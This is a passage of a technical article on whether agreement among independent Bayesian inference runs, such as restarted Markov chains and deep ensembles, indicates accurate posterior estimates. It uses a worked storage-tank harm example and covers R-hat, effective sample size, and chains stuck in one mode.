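# Disagreement among independent inference runs as a signal of posterior uncertainty

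## What the spread between inference runs can and cannot show

Bayesian inference uses data to update the probability of each hypothesis. An analyst starts with a prior, which is the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is how probable the observed data are under that hypothesis. Rescaling the results so that they add up to one gives the posterior, the probability distribution over hypotheses, or over a model's parameters, given the data.

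Practitioners can rarely compute a posterior exactly outside textbook problems, so they use approximate methods. These methods seldom come with a certified bound on their error, and a common check is to repeat the whole computation with a new starting point and new random numbers. Each complete execution is a *run*, and the variation between runs' answers to the same question is their *spread*. Many people read a small spread as a sign that the answer is right.

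An engineer must decide whether to raise the pressure in an old storage tank. She considers two theories, that the weld is sound and that it has a crack. A theory here is a complete hypothesis about how the world produces the data, and it also gives a probability of harm for each action. Half of all tanks of this age have a cracked weld, so each theory has a prior of 0.5. A scan of the weld comes back clean, as it does for 84% of sound welds and 36% of cracked ones. Multiplying each prior by the probability of a clean scan gives 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42 for the sound weld and 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 for the cracked one. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.60, gives a posterior of 0.7 for the sound weld and 0.3 for the crack.

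Now suppose that at the higher pressure a sound tank bursts with probability 0.02 and a cracked one with probability 0.62. The probability that raising the pressure causes harm, averaged over the posterior, is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.62 = 0.20.

Averaging over two theories takes one line of calculation. In a neural network, every setting of the thousands or billions of adjustable weights is a hypothesis, and the rescaling step needs a sum over all those settings. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) states that in deep learning both the posterior and the predictions that average over it are intractable, meaning no feasible computation gives them exactly.

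### Three kinds of run

A Markov chain run starts at one hypothesis and moves to others in random steps. The rules for these steps make the run visit each region of the hypothesis space in proportion to its posterior probability in the long run. The user discards the early steps, which still depend on the starting point, and treats the rest as a sample from the posterior.

A variational run uses an optimiser to search a fixed, simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, for the member closest to the posterior, called the variational fit. According to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), the question to ask is how large a gap remains between the fit and the posterior.

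A training run starts a neural network from random weights and adjusts them until the network fits the data. It produces a single hypothesis, with no distribution over hypotheses. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights.

### Where a safety claim depends on the answer

An error of unknown size is a bigger problem when certifying that a machine is safe than in most data analysis. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and the specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. A distribution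 over world models would in theory protect against confident mistakes in novel situations. But exact Bayesian induction is typically intractable, so Dalrymple and colleagues rely on approximations that they expect to converge to the true posterior as computation grows. Even if they are right, the distance between a particular approximation and the posterior can remain unknown.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a verifier that rejects an action when an upper bound on its probability of harm is too high. The paper derives such bounds from the posterior over theories, but the system has only an estimate of that posterior. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also relies on an estimated posterior. Its predictor, trained to approximate the posterior, also serves as a guardrail,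 and the system withholds an answer when giving it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm too far above those of staying silent. The paper's theorem addresses predictors that underestimate harm in a coordinated way, but does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes of the kind caused by too little data or computing power.

So the computational mistakes need another check, and the obvious low-effort one is to repeat the inference. Some people go further and act on the highest harm estimate from any run.

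### Uncertainty, error and spread

*Posterior uncertainty*, *inference error* and *spread* are easy to confuse. Posterior uncertainty is how widely the exact posterior is distributed over hypotheses. In the tank example, this is the 0.7 to 0.3 split. It would remain even with perfect computation, and only more evidence about the weld could change it. Inference error is the gap between what a computation reports and what the exact posterior implies. A run that reports a harm probability of 0.02 for the tank has an inference error of 0.18. Spread is the disagreement among runs, and it is the only one of the three that a user can read directly from them.

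If four runs all do the tank arithmetic correctly, each reports 0.7 and 0.3 and a harm probability of 0.20, so the spread is zero. The tank is still either fairly safe or more likely than not to burst, depending on the weld, and the runs' agreement gives the engineer no evidence about which.

Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, give a real example of runs that agree closely even though the posterior is wide. They estimated how long patients took to recover in an influenza outbreak at a British boarding school, using two weeks of daily counts of students in bed. They ran the whole inference five times, each time with four chains and 4,000 retained draws. All five runs put the median recovery time at 1.85 days and gave nearly the same 90% interval, from about 1.61 to 2.12 days. More simulation would not narrow this interval, because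 its width comes from the limited data and from natural variation among patients. When they cut each run to 40 draws, the medians ranged from 1.79 to 1.86 days, although the posterior was unchanged because it depends only on the model and the data.

### What a user wants from the spread

Whether a small spread is good news depends on what each run returns.

A Markov chain or a variational fit returns a whole distribution. Every run has the same target, so exact runs would agree, and any difference between them must come from error. For Markov chains, the standard check for this error is R-hat, which compares variation between chains with variation within them.

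When each run returns a single hypothesis, as each member of a deep ensemble does, a user wants the runs to differ because their spread represents the posterior. Suppose each run on the tank drew one theory at random from the posterior. About seven runs in ten would return the theory that the weld is sound, which gives a harm probability of 0.02, and about three in ten would return the theory that it is cracked, which gives 0.62. Over many runs, the average harm probability would approach 0.20 and the standard deviation about 0.27, which are the correct values under the posterior. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) describes the set of trained networks as analogous to a posterior, since in both cases the prediction is an average over parameter values. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of ensembles for El Niño forecasting, also treats disagreement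 among the networks as a range of plausible predictions.

Networks with different random starts are not guaranteed to behave like draws from a posterior, however. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs an example where they do not. The networks learn from many simulated problems, each with a hidden coin toss that sets the probability of an event to either 0.9 or 0.1. The data in each problem carry no information about the toss. If the networks sampled the posterior faithfully, half their answers would be 0.9 and half 0.1, and their disagreement would measure the uncertainty correctly. But ordinary training rewards answering 0.5, the correct average, so every network converges on it. In Young's experiment with ensembles of eight small networks, the uncertainty about the event that came from not knowing the toss stayed at 0.368 nats (a unit of information).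 As training brought the networks closer to the correct average, the ensemble's estimate of that uncertainty fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end.

Exact computation would produce zero spread among runs that each return a whole distribution, but zero spread among runs that each return a single hypothesis may mean that they fail to represent the posterior uncertainty.

### Half of any gap is error

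Now go back to runs that all aim at one number, such as the harm probability averaged over the posterior. Call the exact value *q*, let two runs report *a* and *b*, and let *d* be the gap between the reports. The distance from *a* to *b* cannot be longer than the route from *a* to *q* and on to *b*:

d = |a − b| ≤ |a − q| + |q − b|

At least one of the two runs must be wrong by d/2 or more, because if both errors on the right were smaller than d/2, their sum would be smaller than d, which is impossible. This holds for any method, model or random numbers, and does not require knowing *q*. However, it does not show which run is that far off.

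A gap between two runs implies error only if both runs estimate the same quantity. Runs with different priors or different data have different exact answers, so they can disagree without any error. Runs that each use a single hypothesis can too. Two draws from the tank posterior may give 0.02 and 0.62, and each can be correct under its own hypothesis. If both are treated as estimates of the posterior average, 0.20, at least one must be off by at least 0.30, half the gap between them. In this case the second is off by 0.42.

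Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, use an exact version of the same fact. The average error of two reports equals half the gap between them plus the distance from *q* to the interval they span, which is zero if *q* lies inside it. They tested this on language models, using 1,000 small artificial worlds whose exact posteriors they could compute, and asked for the probability of the same event through two differently built requests. These were two requests to one model, not two inference runs, but the algebra is identical. In one example, the exact probability was 0.694, and a commercial decision service named Jev answered 0.84 to one request and 0.97 to the other. The average error was about 0.211, but half the gap was only 0.065, so someone who saw only the answers would have missed more than two thirds of the error.

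Over all the worlds, half the gap between paired answers accounted for between 11% and 52% of the average error, depending on the model. Kev, the open model at the low end of that range, was more self-consistent than Jev, the model at the high end, but less accurate. Kev's paired answers differed by 0.063 on average, and its average error was 0.294. Jev's differed by 0.194, and its average error was 0.186.

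### Average error is shared error plus spread

With more than two runs, squared errors give a tidier result. Let *n* runs report r₁, …, rₙ, let *m* be their mean, and let *q* again be the exact answer. Split the error of each run in two:

rᵢ − q = (m − q) + (rᵢ − m)

Square both sides and average over the runs. The squares of the two parts appear, along with a cross term, 2(m − q) times the average of (rᵢ − m). Deviations from a mean average to zero, so the cross term vanishes:

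average of (rᵢ − q)² = (m − q)² + average of (rᵢ − m)²

The left side is the average squared error of the runs. The middle term is the squared error of their mean, where m − q is the *shared error*, the part that all the runs have in common. The last term is the variance of the runs, which measures their spread. The identity holds exactly for any set of numbers. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), which goes through the same steps for probability forecasts, credits it to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in 1994 as the ambiguity decomposition. *MCMC Can See Can't See* (Matsui Smola, 2026) gives the same split for runs that return whole distributions, and also proves that no finite list of checks can certify that a chain has converged.

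Since a square is never negative, the spread is a lower bound on the average squared error. A large spread therefore proves that the runs are, on average, poor estimates of *q*, but a small spread puts no upper limit on the error, because the formula for the spread does not contain *q*.

Suppose four runs on the tank give harm probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.03. Their mean is 0.025, and each is 0.005 from it, so the spread is 0.005² = 0.000025. The exact answer is 0.20, so the shared error is −0.175 and its square is 0.030625. The average squared error is the sum of the spread and the squared shared error, 0.03065, and the spread accounts for less than a thousandth of it. The largest gap between runs is 0.01, so the half-gap argument shows only that at least one run is off by at least 0.005, although every run is off by at least 0.17.

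A run that gives the crack a weight of 1.7% instead of 30% reports a harm probability of 0.03, and a run that never finds the cracked-weld theory reports 0.02. Four runs that all start near the sound-weld theory could easily make these errors. An engineer who refuses any action with a harm probability above 0.05 would approve the higher pressure based on any of the four reports, even the highest. The same four reports would be accurate if the exact answer were 0.025, so the engineer cannot tell from the reports alone whether the runs are right.

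With only a few runs, m − q still includes some random error, because the individual errors have not fully cancelled. If the n runs are independent and each has variance σ² around a common expected answer, this random error contributes about σ²/n to the expected squared error of the mean, so it shrinks towards zero as n grows. More runs do not reduce the distance between that common expected answer and *q*. *Sampling the Funnel* (2026) notes that adding Markov chains reduces only the variance of the pooled estimate, while the length of each chain determines how much bias from the starting points is left. A thousand tank runs of the same kind would determine the 0.025 to several decimal places without reducing the bias.

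Ensembles of trained networks can also agree on a wrong answer. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which evaluates networks that replace slow engineering simulations, warns that ensemble members with highly correlated solutions give narrow uncertainty estimates even if their shared prediction is inaccurate. *Position* (2025), a critique of methods for estimating uncertainty, shows this on synthetic data. In one region, regularisation (a penalty on complicated fits) kept the networks away from the true function, and their predictions were systematically wrong although they differed little from each other.

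Small spread, then, is evidence of accuracy only if something outside the runs suggests that their errors are not mostly shared. The best evidence is a comparison with a trustworthy answer, and Howe, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *TCBP-JOBS*, made one for part of their problem. They wanted the failure rate of a decoder, the program that works out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. At low hardware error rates, the decoder fails too rarely for direct simulation, so they used Markov chains that move only among failing cases, with eight independent runs per setting. They caution that if every chain misses some class of failures, the runs can agree on a rate that is too low.

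At five settings, failures were common enough to count directly, and the ratio of the chain-based estimate to the direct count ranged from 0.79 to 0.98. Each ratio is within about two standard errors of 1, but all five are below 1 and their weighted mean is 0.92 ± 0.04, which hints at a shared underestimate of perhaps 8%. That is a small error for a failure rate, but it would make failures seem rarer than they are. The method is meant for much lower hardware error rates, where failures are too rare to count directly and the size of any shared error is unknown.

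## Comparing restarted Markov chains

A Markov chain can sample from a posterior without computing the sum over all hypotheses that exact inference needs. In the tank example, the chain can start at either theory, say the sound weld. At each step, the computer proposes the other theory and compares their products of prior and likelihood, 0.42 for the sound weld and 0.18 for the crack. If the proposed theory has the larger product, the chain moves to it. If it has the smaller product, the chain moves with probability 0.18/0.42 = 3/7, the ratio of the two products, and otherwise stays. The computer then records the current theory as one draw and repeats the step.

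The draws end up in the right proportions because the moves in the two directions balance. If the chain is at the sound weld with probability 0.7, it is there and leaves for the crack with probability 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3. It is at the crack and returns with probability 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. So once the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, they stay there. Dividing both products by their sum would not change the ratio 3/7, so the chain can run without computing the sum.

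This is the Metropolis algorithm. In a model with many parameters, a Metropolis chain can only try hypotheses near its current one. *Field-level inference in cosmology* (2025) shows that very short steps make the chain move slowly, while very long ones mostly land on improbable hypotheses, so the chain stays where it is. Another common method, the Gibbs sampler, redraws one parameter at a time from its distribution given the current values of the others.

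Users discard the early steps of each chain, called the warmup, during which many samplers also tune their step size. Margossian and Gelman suggest using about half of each chain for warmup at first, and running at least three chains from different starting points. Warmup reduces the bias from the starting point, and the draws after it reduce the random error.

### A chain that looks settled

It is hard to tell from one chain whether the warmup was long enough. Gelman and Rubin (1992), in *A Single Series from the Gibbs Sampler Provides a False Sense of Security*, showed this with the Ising model of magnetism. They used a square grid of 10,000 sites, each pointing up or down, with neighbours tending to match. They tracked how strongly neighbours matched, on a scale where random settings give about 0 and a grid with every site alike gives 1. According to theory, the correct distribution of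 this number is close to a bell curve with a mean near 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.01.

One Gibbs sampler was started from random settings and run for 2,000 steps. Over the first 500 steps, it appears to settle after about 300. The next 1,500 steps show that it had not, although it then appears to settle again after a thousand steps or so. A second chain, started with all neighbours matching, also appears to settle within 2,000 steps, but at a higher value, so the problem is visible only when the two chains are compared.

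Gelman and Rubin's chains got stuck because their sampler was very slow, even though the quantity they tracked has a distribution with a single peak. They thought that many posteriors in ordinary statistical work might behave the same way. The more obvious way for a chain to get stuck is for the posterior to have two modes, with so little probability between them that the chain almost never crosses.

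### R-hat

Gelman and Rubin's remedy was to run several chains and compare them, and R-hat comes from that proposal. For any quantity that each draw determines, such as one parameter, let *W* be the variance of the draws within a chain, averaged over the chains. Let *B* be the variance of the chains' means. In the form that Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2022) use in *Nested R̂*,

R-hat = √(1 + B/W)

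Suppose four chains each have a within-chain variance W of 1, with two centred at −3 and two at +3. The mean of the four centres is 0, so their squared distances from it add up to 36. Dividing by the number of chains minus one gives B = 36/3 = 12, and R-hat is √13, or about 3.6. If all four chains had the same mean, B would be 0 and R-hat would be 1.

Other papers multiply B by the number of draws per chain and later divide by the same number, which doesn't change the result. Older versions of the statistic shrink W slightly in the numerator, so they can fall below 1 when chains are short.

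W underestimates the posterior variance when the chains have explored only part of the posterior. Adding B corrects for this, but overcorrects if the starting points are more spread out than the posterior. As the chains grow longer, W and B + W both approach the posterior variance, and R-hat approaches 1. But R-hat is also near 1 when all the chains are in the same mode and have missed the others. *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that, for some samplers in high dimensions, inaccurate runs pass the R-hat check with high probability.

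### Different chains with the same R-hat

Because the original R-hat compares only the chains' means, chains can differ in many other ways and still pass. Suppose one chain drifts steadily from −3 to +3 and another from +3 to −3. Neither has settled, but both have a mean of 0, so B = 0 and R-hat = 1. The usual remedy is to split each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains. The four halves have means of −1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5, which gives B = 3. The variance within each half is 0.75, so R-hat rises to √5, or about 2.2.

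Splitting chains does not help R-hat detect a chain with the right centre but the wrong width. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) simulated four chains of 1,000 draws, one of which had only a third of the variance of the others, as if it had failed to explore the tails. R-hat was well below 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions. The paper's remedy, folding, replaces each draw with its distance from the median of all draws. The narrow chain's distances are smaller on average, so the chains now have different means. For normal distributions with variances of 1 and 1/3, the average distances are 0.80 and 0.46, and R-hat on the distances is about 1.05, which fails a limit of 1.01 but passes the old limit of 1.1.

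Vehtari and colleagues also shifted one of four chains sampled from a distribution with such heavy tails that its variance is infinite. A few enormous draws inflate the within-chain variance W so much that the shift barely affects R-hat, which again stays close to 1. Rank-normalising fixes this by pooling the draws from all chains, ranking them, and replacing each draw with the value a normal distribution would have at that rank. The size of an enormous draw then affects only its rank. Vehtari and colleagues recommend computing R-hat on both the ranked draws and their ranked distances from the median, and reporting the larger value.

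Some differences between chains still go undetected. In *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2023) combined three chains that follow an exponential distribution with one that follows a uniform distribution, chosen to have the same mean and the same average distance from its median. Neither the original R-hat nor the ranked and folded version detected the mismatch.

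In their own version, Moins and colleagues compute R-hat at every possible value *x*. They replace each draw by 1 if it is at or below x and by 0 if it is above, so a chain's mean becomes the share of its draws at or below x. In the example, the exponential chains have no draws below 0 and the uniform chain has about 14% of its draws there, so the formula above gives an R-hat of about 1.08 at x = 0. The reported value is the largest R-hat over all x. With unlimited draws, it equals 1 only if all chains have the same distribution. The largest of many noisy values tends to be high, so Moins and colleagues set the limit at 1.02 for four chains and 1.03 for eight.

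All of these repairs make R-hat more sensitive to differences between the chains, but none adds information about regions that no chain visited. The counterexample from Moins and colleagues is rather contrived, and they concede that such cases may never come up in practice. The narrow chain is a more realistic worry, since a sampler that cannot reach the tails produces that pattern.

### Effective sample size and the move from 1.1 to 1.01

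Chains that have settled can still give poor answers if they are too short, because each draw resembles the one before. The effective sample size, or ESS, is the number of independent draws that would give the same sampling variance. For a settled chain of *N* draws,

ESS = N / (1 + 2 × the sum of the correlations between draws 1, 2, 3, … steps apart)

If draws k steps apart have a correlation of 0.95ᵏ, the correlations sum to 19, and the denominator in the effective sample size formula is 1 + 2 × 19 = 39. A sample of 4,000 such draws therefore estimates the mean about as precisely as 103 independent draws.

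Vats and Knudson (2020), in *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic*, connect this number to R-hat. The mean of a settled chain varies around the correct value with a variance of about W divided by that chain's ESS. So B/W is roughly one over the ESS per chain, and for *n* chains with a combined ESS,

R-hat ≈ √(1 + n/ESS)

Researchers long used 1.1 as the upper limit for R-hat. By this formula, an R-hat of 1.1 corresponds to about five independent draws per chain, which is far too few to estimate a mean well. A value of 1.01 corresponds to about 50. Vats and Knudson examined 100 randomly chosen papers from 2017 that cited Gelman and Rubin's original method. They found that 43 used a limit of 1.1, ten used a looser limit, and only 13 used 1.01 or stricter.

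A second argument against 1.1 is that the variation between chains can fall and then rise again. The original reasoning assumed that it only falls. It treated R-hat as the factor by which the spread of the draws might still shrink with more simulation, so a value of 1.1 left little to gain. Vehtari and colleagues point out that the first part of a simulation can pull all chains towards the centre of the distribution before they spread out again. In some of their examples, R-hat dipped below 1.1 well before convergence, but it dipped below 1.01 much more rarely. They therefore recommend 1.01, and *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) describes it as standard practice to run until R-hat is below 1.01 for every parameter and quantity of interest. *A comparison of Markov Chain Monte Carlo algorithms for Bayesian inference* (2026) still gives 1.1 as its example of a common criterion.

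Even an R-hat cutoff of 1.01 can be too loose. Vats and Knudson ran three chains for 150 steps on a simple bell-shaped distribution and dropped the first half of each. R-hat was 1.0053, but the estimated distribution was far from the true one. They propose setting the cutoff according to the precision the user wants. For example, a 95% interval for the mean that is a tenth of a posterior standard deviation wide requires an effective sample size (ESS) of 1,537, which corresponds to an R-hat of about 1.001 for three chains.

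A strict limit on R-hat also causes false alarms. Moins and colleagues calculate how often R-hat at a given x would exceed 1.01 for four fully converged chains. This happens 4% of the time with a total ESS of 400, but 57% of the time with an ESS of 100. In the influenza example, the five runs that Margossian and Gelman cut to 40 draws had R-hats between 0.95 and 1.22, even though their chains had nearly settled. A high R-hat from very short chains is therefore weak evidence of poor convergence.

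Vehtari and colleagues recommend running at least four chains and relying on R-hat only if the effective sample size (ESS) is above 400. They distinguish the ESS for the centre of the distribution (bulk-ESS) from the ESS for its 5% and 95% quantiles (tail-ESS), because chains often estimate the tails less well.

Eguchi, Kawashima and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence fragility in probit Bayesian kernel machine regression*, counted how often a program that estimates the joint health effects of several pollutants meets these standards. The program returned a result for 430 of 431 simulated tasks. Only 55 had an R-hat of 1.01 or less for every parameter, and only 30 of those also had a bulk-ESS and a tail-ESS of at least 400.

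Longer chains did not always help. For three small datasets, R-hats were at most 1.011 with chains of 50,000 steps but reached 1.313 with 100,000. In a harder setting, none of 40 tasks passed. A user who saw only the program's normal output would have had no warning in any of these cases.

### Separating the starting point from short sampling

R-hat is high when chains still depend on their starting points, and also when they no longer do but are too short. The first problem requires more warmup or a better sampler, while the second requires only more draws. Margossian and colleagues separate the two by splitting the variance of the chain means.

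Let a chain start at *s* and end up with the mean *c*. Let *g(s)* be the average result of all chains that could start at s, over their random numbers, and let *G* be the average of g(s) over all starting points. Then

c − G = (g(s) − G) + (c − g(s))

Now square both sides and average over starting points and random numbers. The cross term vanishes, because for any fixed start c is on average equal to g(s). What remains is

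variance of c = variance of g(s) + average variance of c for a fixed start

The first term on the right is due to the starting point and shrinks to zero as the warmup gets longer. The second is due to short sampling. It stays above zero however long the warmup is, and shrinks only as the chain collects more draws. B estimates the sum of the two.

The part of the variance due to the start matters more for safety because it is a clue to the bias, which the user can never observe, whereas the variance can be estimated. In the case that Margossian and colleagues solve exactly, where both the posterior and the starting distribution are bell curves, the squared bias and this part of the variance eventually shrink at the same rate.

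When a graphics processor runs hundreds of chains at once, short sampling makes R-hat hard to use. Margossian and colleagues ran 512 chains on a curved two-dimensional distribution, with 200 steps of warmup. One more draw from each chain was enough to match the precision of 100 independent draws. Yet R-hat could stay above 1.01 even after 1,000 draws per chain, because it depends on the information in each chain, not the total across chains.

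Nested R-hat solves this by starting the chains in groups and comparing the group means. All chains in a group begin at the same point but use different random numbers. Averaging 100 chains in a group divides the variance from sampling error by 100, because their errors are independent, but leaves any remaining variance from the starting point unchanged, because they share that point.

Suppose the draws within a chain have a variance of 1, and short sampling gives the chain means a variance of 0.2. Ordinary R-hat is then √1.2, or about 1.10, even if the starting points no longer matter. If the starting points add another 0.1 to the variance of the chain means, R-hat is √1.3, or about 1.14, which is hard to tell from 1.10. Averaging over groups of 100 chains that share a starting point reduces the sampling part to 0.002, and the variance of the draws within a group is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. Nested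 R-hat is then √(1 + 0.002/1.2) ≈ 1.001 if the starting points no longer matter, and √(1 + 0.102/1.2) ≈ 1.04 if they still add 0.1.

Margossian and colleagues tested nested R-hat on six distributions with 2,048 chains in 16 groups, taking one draw per chain and repeating the test ten times. When nested R-hat was below their threshold of about 1.004, the errors were close to those expected from converged chains, although large errors were sometimes a little more common. On a distribution with two separated modes, the chains had not converged after 1,000 warmup steps, and nested R-hat stayed high.

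With only two groups, all chains may agree by chance early on, while with 1,024 groups of two chains each, averaging removes little of the sampling noise. For 2,048 chains, the recommended number is between 8 and 256 groups, each with its own starting point.

### Disagreement that comes from the model

Sometimes chains disagree because the model makes the same predictions when two of its parts swap labels. In *The MCMC convergence graph*, Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026) fitted a model of how the painkiller remifentanil moves through the body to measurements from 65 people. The model has a central compartment, where the drug enters and leaves, and two outer ones that exchange the drug with it. Nothing in the model determines which outer compartment is number one and which is number two.

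Three of eight chains gave the first compartment an exchange rate of 0.014 per minute and the second 0.213. The other five gave the first 0.214 and the second 0.015. Swapping the compartments does not change the predicted drug concentration. R-hat for the four exchange rates was between 8 and 18, which would normally mean that the run had failed completely, but it was about 1.002 for the parameters that do not depend on how the compartments are numbered, such as the rate at which the drug leaves the body.

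One remedy is to match the labels before comparing the chains. *Endogeneity-Aware Cognitive Diagnostic Model for Multidomain Ordinal Assessments* (2026) does this for a model of the skills behind test answers, where the numbering of the skills is also arbitrary. After matching, 99.89% of the R-hat values were below 1.05. However, the matching used the true table of which skills each question needs, which is known only in a simulation.

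In other cases the modes represent different explanations. Gu and colleagues generated data from two straight lines and fitted a model with only one line. Each chain settled on one of the two, and R-hat was between 26 and 45 for the parameters that differed between the lines. More computing time would not fix this, because one line cannot describe both halves of the data. Margossian and Gelman likewise advise that computational trouble often signals a problem with the model, and that longer runs may be the wrong response.

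The convergence graph of Gu and colleagues helps distinguish chains that form groups from chains that all fail to settle, which a single high R-hat cannot do. Each chain is a point, and two chains are linked if the R-hat for that pair is below a limit, usually 1.05. In the example with two chains centred at −3 and two at +3, each pair on the same side has an R-hat near 1, while a pair on opposite sides has B = 18 and an R-hat of √19, or about 4.4. The graph therefore consists of two linked pairs. If all chains are in one connected group, they have explored the same region. Several groups suggest several modes, and a chain with no links has either found a mode alone or failed to settle.

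To confirm every mode with at least two chains, a user needs at least twice as many chains as modes, and usually many more. If each of *n* chains is equally likely to land in any of *M* modes, the expected number of chains that are alone in their mode is

n × (1 − 1/M)ⁿ⁻¹

For three modes, this is about 0.8 with six chains, 0.5 with eight and 0.002 with 24. Gu and colleagues tried every number of chains from 2 to 100 on a distribution with three modes, ten times each. The graph showed all three modes every time only with 23 or more chains. Adding chains also has a drawback, because each chain may independently fail to settle. If each has a 1% risk of this, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 chains will be isolated.

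The limit for linking chains also has to be chosen carefully. With the three modes slightly wider, a limit of 1.05 no longer linked every chain to at least one other, and the limit had to be raised above 1.11. The paper advises checking that the number of groups stays the same over a range of limits.

The size of a group of chains depends on the starting points and the sampler, so it is not an estimate of the posterior probability of the group's mode. Suppose eight chains on the tank each settle on one theory and never leave. If five settle on the sound weld and three on the crack, their average harm probability is 5/8 × 0.02 + 3/8 × 0.62 = 0.245. If seven settle on the sound weld and one on the crack, it is 0.095. The posterior is the same in both cases, and the correct harm probability is 0.20. A split like this shows that at least two explanations have very different consequences, but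 it does not show how probable each one is.

### Comparing chains on the harm probability

Looking at parameters alone can be misleading, as the drug model shows. The swapped labels would not affect a safety decision that depends on the drug's concentration, but an analyst who looked only at the exchange rates would reject a run that was good enough. Neural networks have far more interchangeable parts, and Margossian and Gelman point out that the goal there is accurate predictions, or even just a decision based on them, not knowledge of the weights.

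The opposite can also happen, and it is more dangerous. Each draw is a theory with its own harm probability, so each chain also produces a sequence of harm probabilities. Suppose most theories give a harm probability of 0.02, but those in one small region give 0.62. Three chains have 1% of their draws in that region, and a fourth has 9%. Their average harm probabilities are 0.026, 0.026, 0.026 and 0.074, so an engineer with a limit of 0.05 would approve the action based on any of the first three chains but refuse it based on the fourth.

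Suppose the theories in that region differ from the rest by two units in a parameter whose within-chain variance is about 1. The chains' means for this parameter are 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.18, which gives B = 0.0064 and an R-hat of 1.003, within the limit of 1.01. R-hat for the harm probability is 1.03, which fails that limit but would easily have passed the old one.

Vats and Knudson point out that R-hat is tied to the effective sample size only for the quantity the user computes it on. Vehtari and colleagues warn that the usual R-hat, which concerns the mean, is a poor guide to rare events. Harm is often a rare event. If a decision depends on how much of the posterior lies above a harm limit, the version of R-hat by Moins and colleagues can compare the chains at exactly that limit.

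R-hat measures the gaps between chains relative to the variation within them, so the harm estimates themselves still need checking. An R-hat of 1.01 allows the chain means to have a standard deviation of about 14% of that within a chain. In the tank example, the harm probability has a posterior standard deviation of about 0.27, so the estimates from individual chains could still have a standard deviation of nearly 0.04, which is large if the limit is 0.05.

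The parameters still need checking too. If no chain ever enters the harmful region, every draw gives a harm probability of 0.02. B and W are then both zero and R-hat is undefined, while the four estimates agree perfectly. A parameter on which the chains differ may be the only visible sign that they have not explored the whole posterior. Margossian and colleagues, following Vehtari and colleagues, describe a suitable practice, which is to compute R-hat for every unknown in the model and then check the size of the random error for the quantities that matter to the decision.

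## How chains can agree on a wrong answer

R-hat compares chains only with each other. If every chain explores the same part of the posterior and misses the rest, the chains agree, but their estimates are all wrong by about the same amount.

Chains agree on a wrong answer most easily when the posterior has several modes with very little probability between them. A mode's basin is the set of starting points from which a chain ends up in that mode. A chain that moves in small steps may never leave the mode whose basin it started in.

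### Good scores with half the posterior missing

Matsui Smola tested this on a posterior with two equally probable modes in ten dimensions. Each mode is a bell curve, and their centres are 16 standard deviations apart. Halfway between them, the probability density is about 40 trillion times lower than at either centre. Four chains started near the centre of the same mode and took 20,000 steps each, using a version of the Metropolis algorithm that favours steps towards higher probability.

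Across 30 repetitions, the largest R-hat for any parameter was 1.0023 and the smallest effective sample size was 4,858. Every repetition met the thresholds that Vehtari and colleagues recommend, an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400, although the chains had missed half of the posterior.

The resulting error is large. For each of the ten parameters, the modes are centred at about 2.53 and −2.53 with a standard deviation of 1, so the correct mean is 0 and standard deviation about 2.72. Chains in the first mode give a mean near 2.53 and a standard deviation near 1.

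The effective sample size does not reflect this, because it measures only random error. Estimating a parameter's mean from a single exact draw from the posterior would give an expected squared error of 2.72², or about 7.4. Estimating it from the 80,000 draws in the four chains gives a squared error of about 2.53², or 6.4, so together they are roughly as accurate as one exact draw. Matsui Smola derives a general limit of this kind, in which the bias that a set of passed checks could miss caps the effective sample size they can guarantee.

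Suppose every theory in the first mode gives a harm probability of 0.02 and every theory in the second gives 0.62. The exact harm probability is 0.32, but all four chains give 0.02. An engineer who takes the highest of the four estimates therefore also gets 0.02.

Stricter limits do not help either. Vats and Knudson used a posterior for a single parameter, with half of its probability in a bell curve centred at 0 with a variance of 2, and half in one centred at 10 with a variance of 0.5. They started five chains in the first mode, with short steps. After 4,100 steps, their improved version of R-hat fell below 1.0016, a far stricter limit than the usual 1.01. The chains had not yet reached the second mode, so their mean was still far from the correct value of 5. When Vats and Knudson made the proposed steps longer, the chains crossed between the modes often. They conclude that the user must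 choose a sampler that explores the posterior well before any analysis of its output can be useful.

Whether chains disagree can depend heavily on where they start. In *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, Roy (2019) ran four chains of 30,000 steps on a distribution with six modes. The chains clearly disagreed when two started in one mode and two in another. When all four started in the same mode, R-hat for both parameters fell below 1.1 within 3,000 steps, and two other standard tests, which check for drift within a single chain, also showed no problem. Numerical integration over the whole region, feasible because the distribution has only two parameters, showed that these chains had missed 88% of the distribution.

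### The chance of missing a mode

Suppose a fraction *b* of the possible starting points lies in the basin of a particular mode, and that a chain never leaves the mode it first reaches. One chain misses that mode with probability 1 − b. If *M* chains start independently, they all miss it with probability

(1 − b)ᴹ

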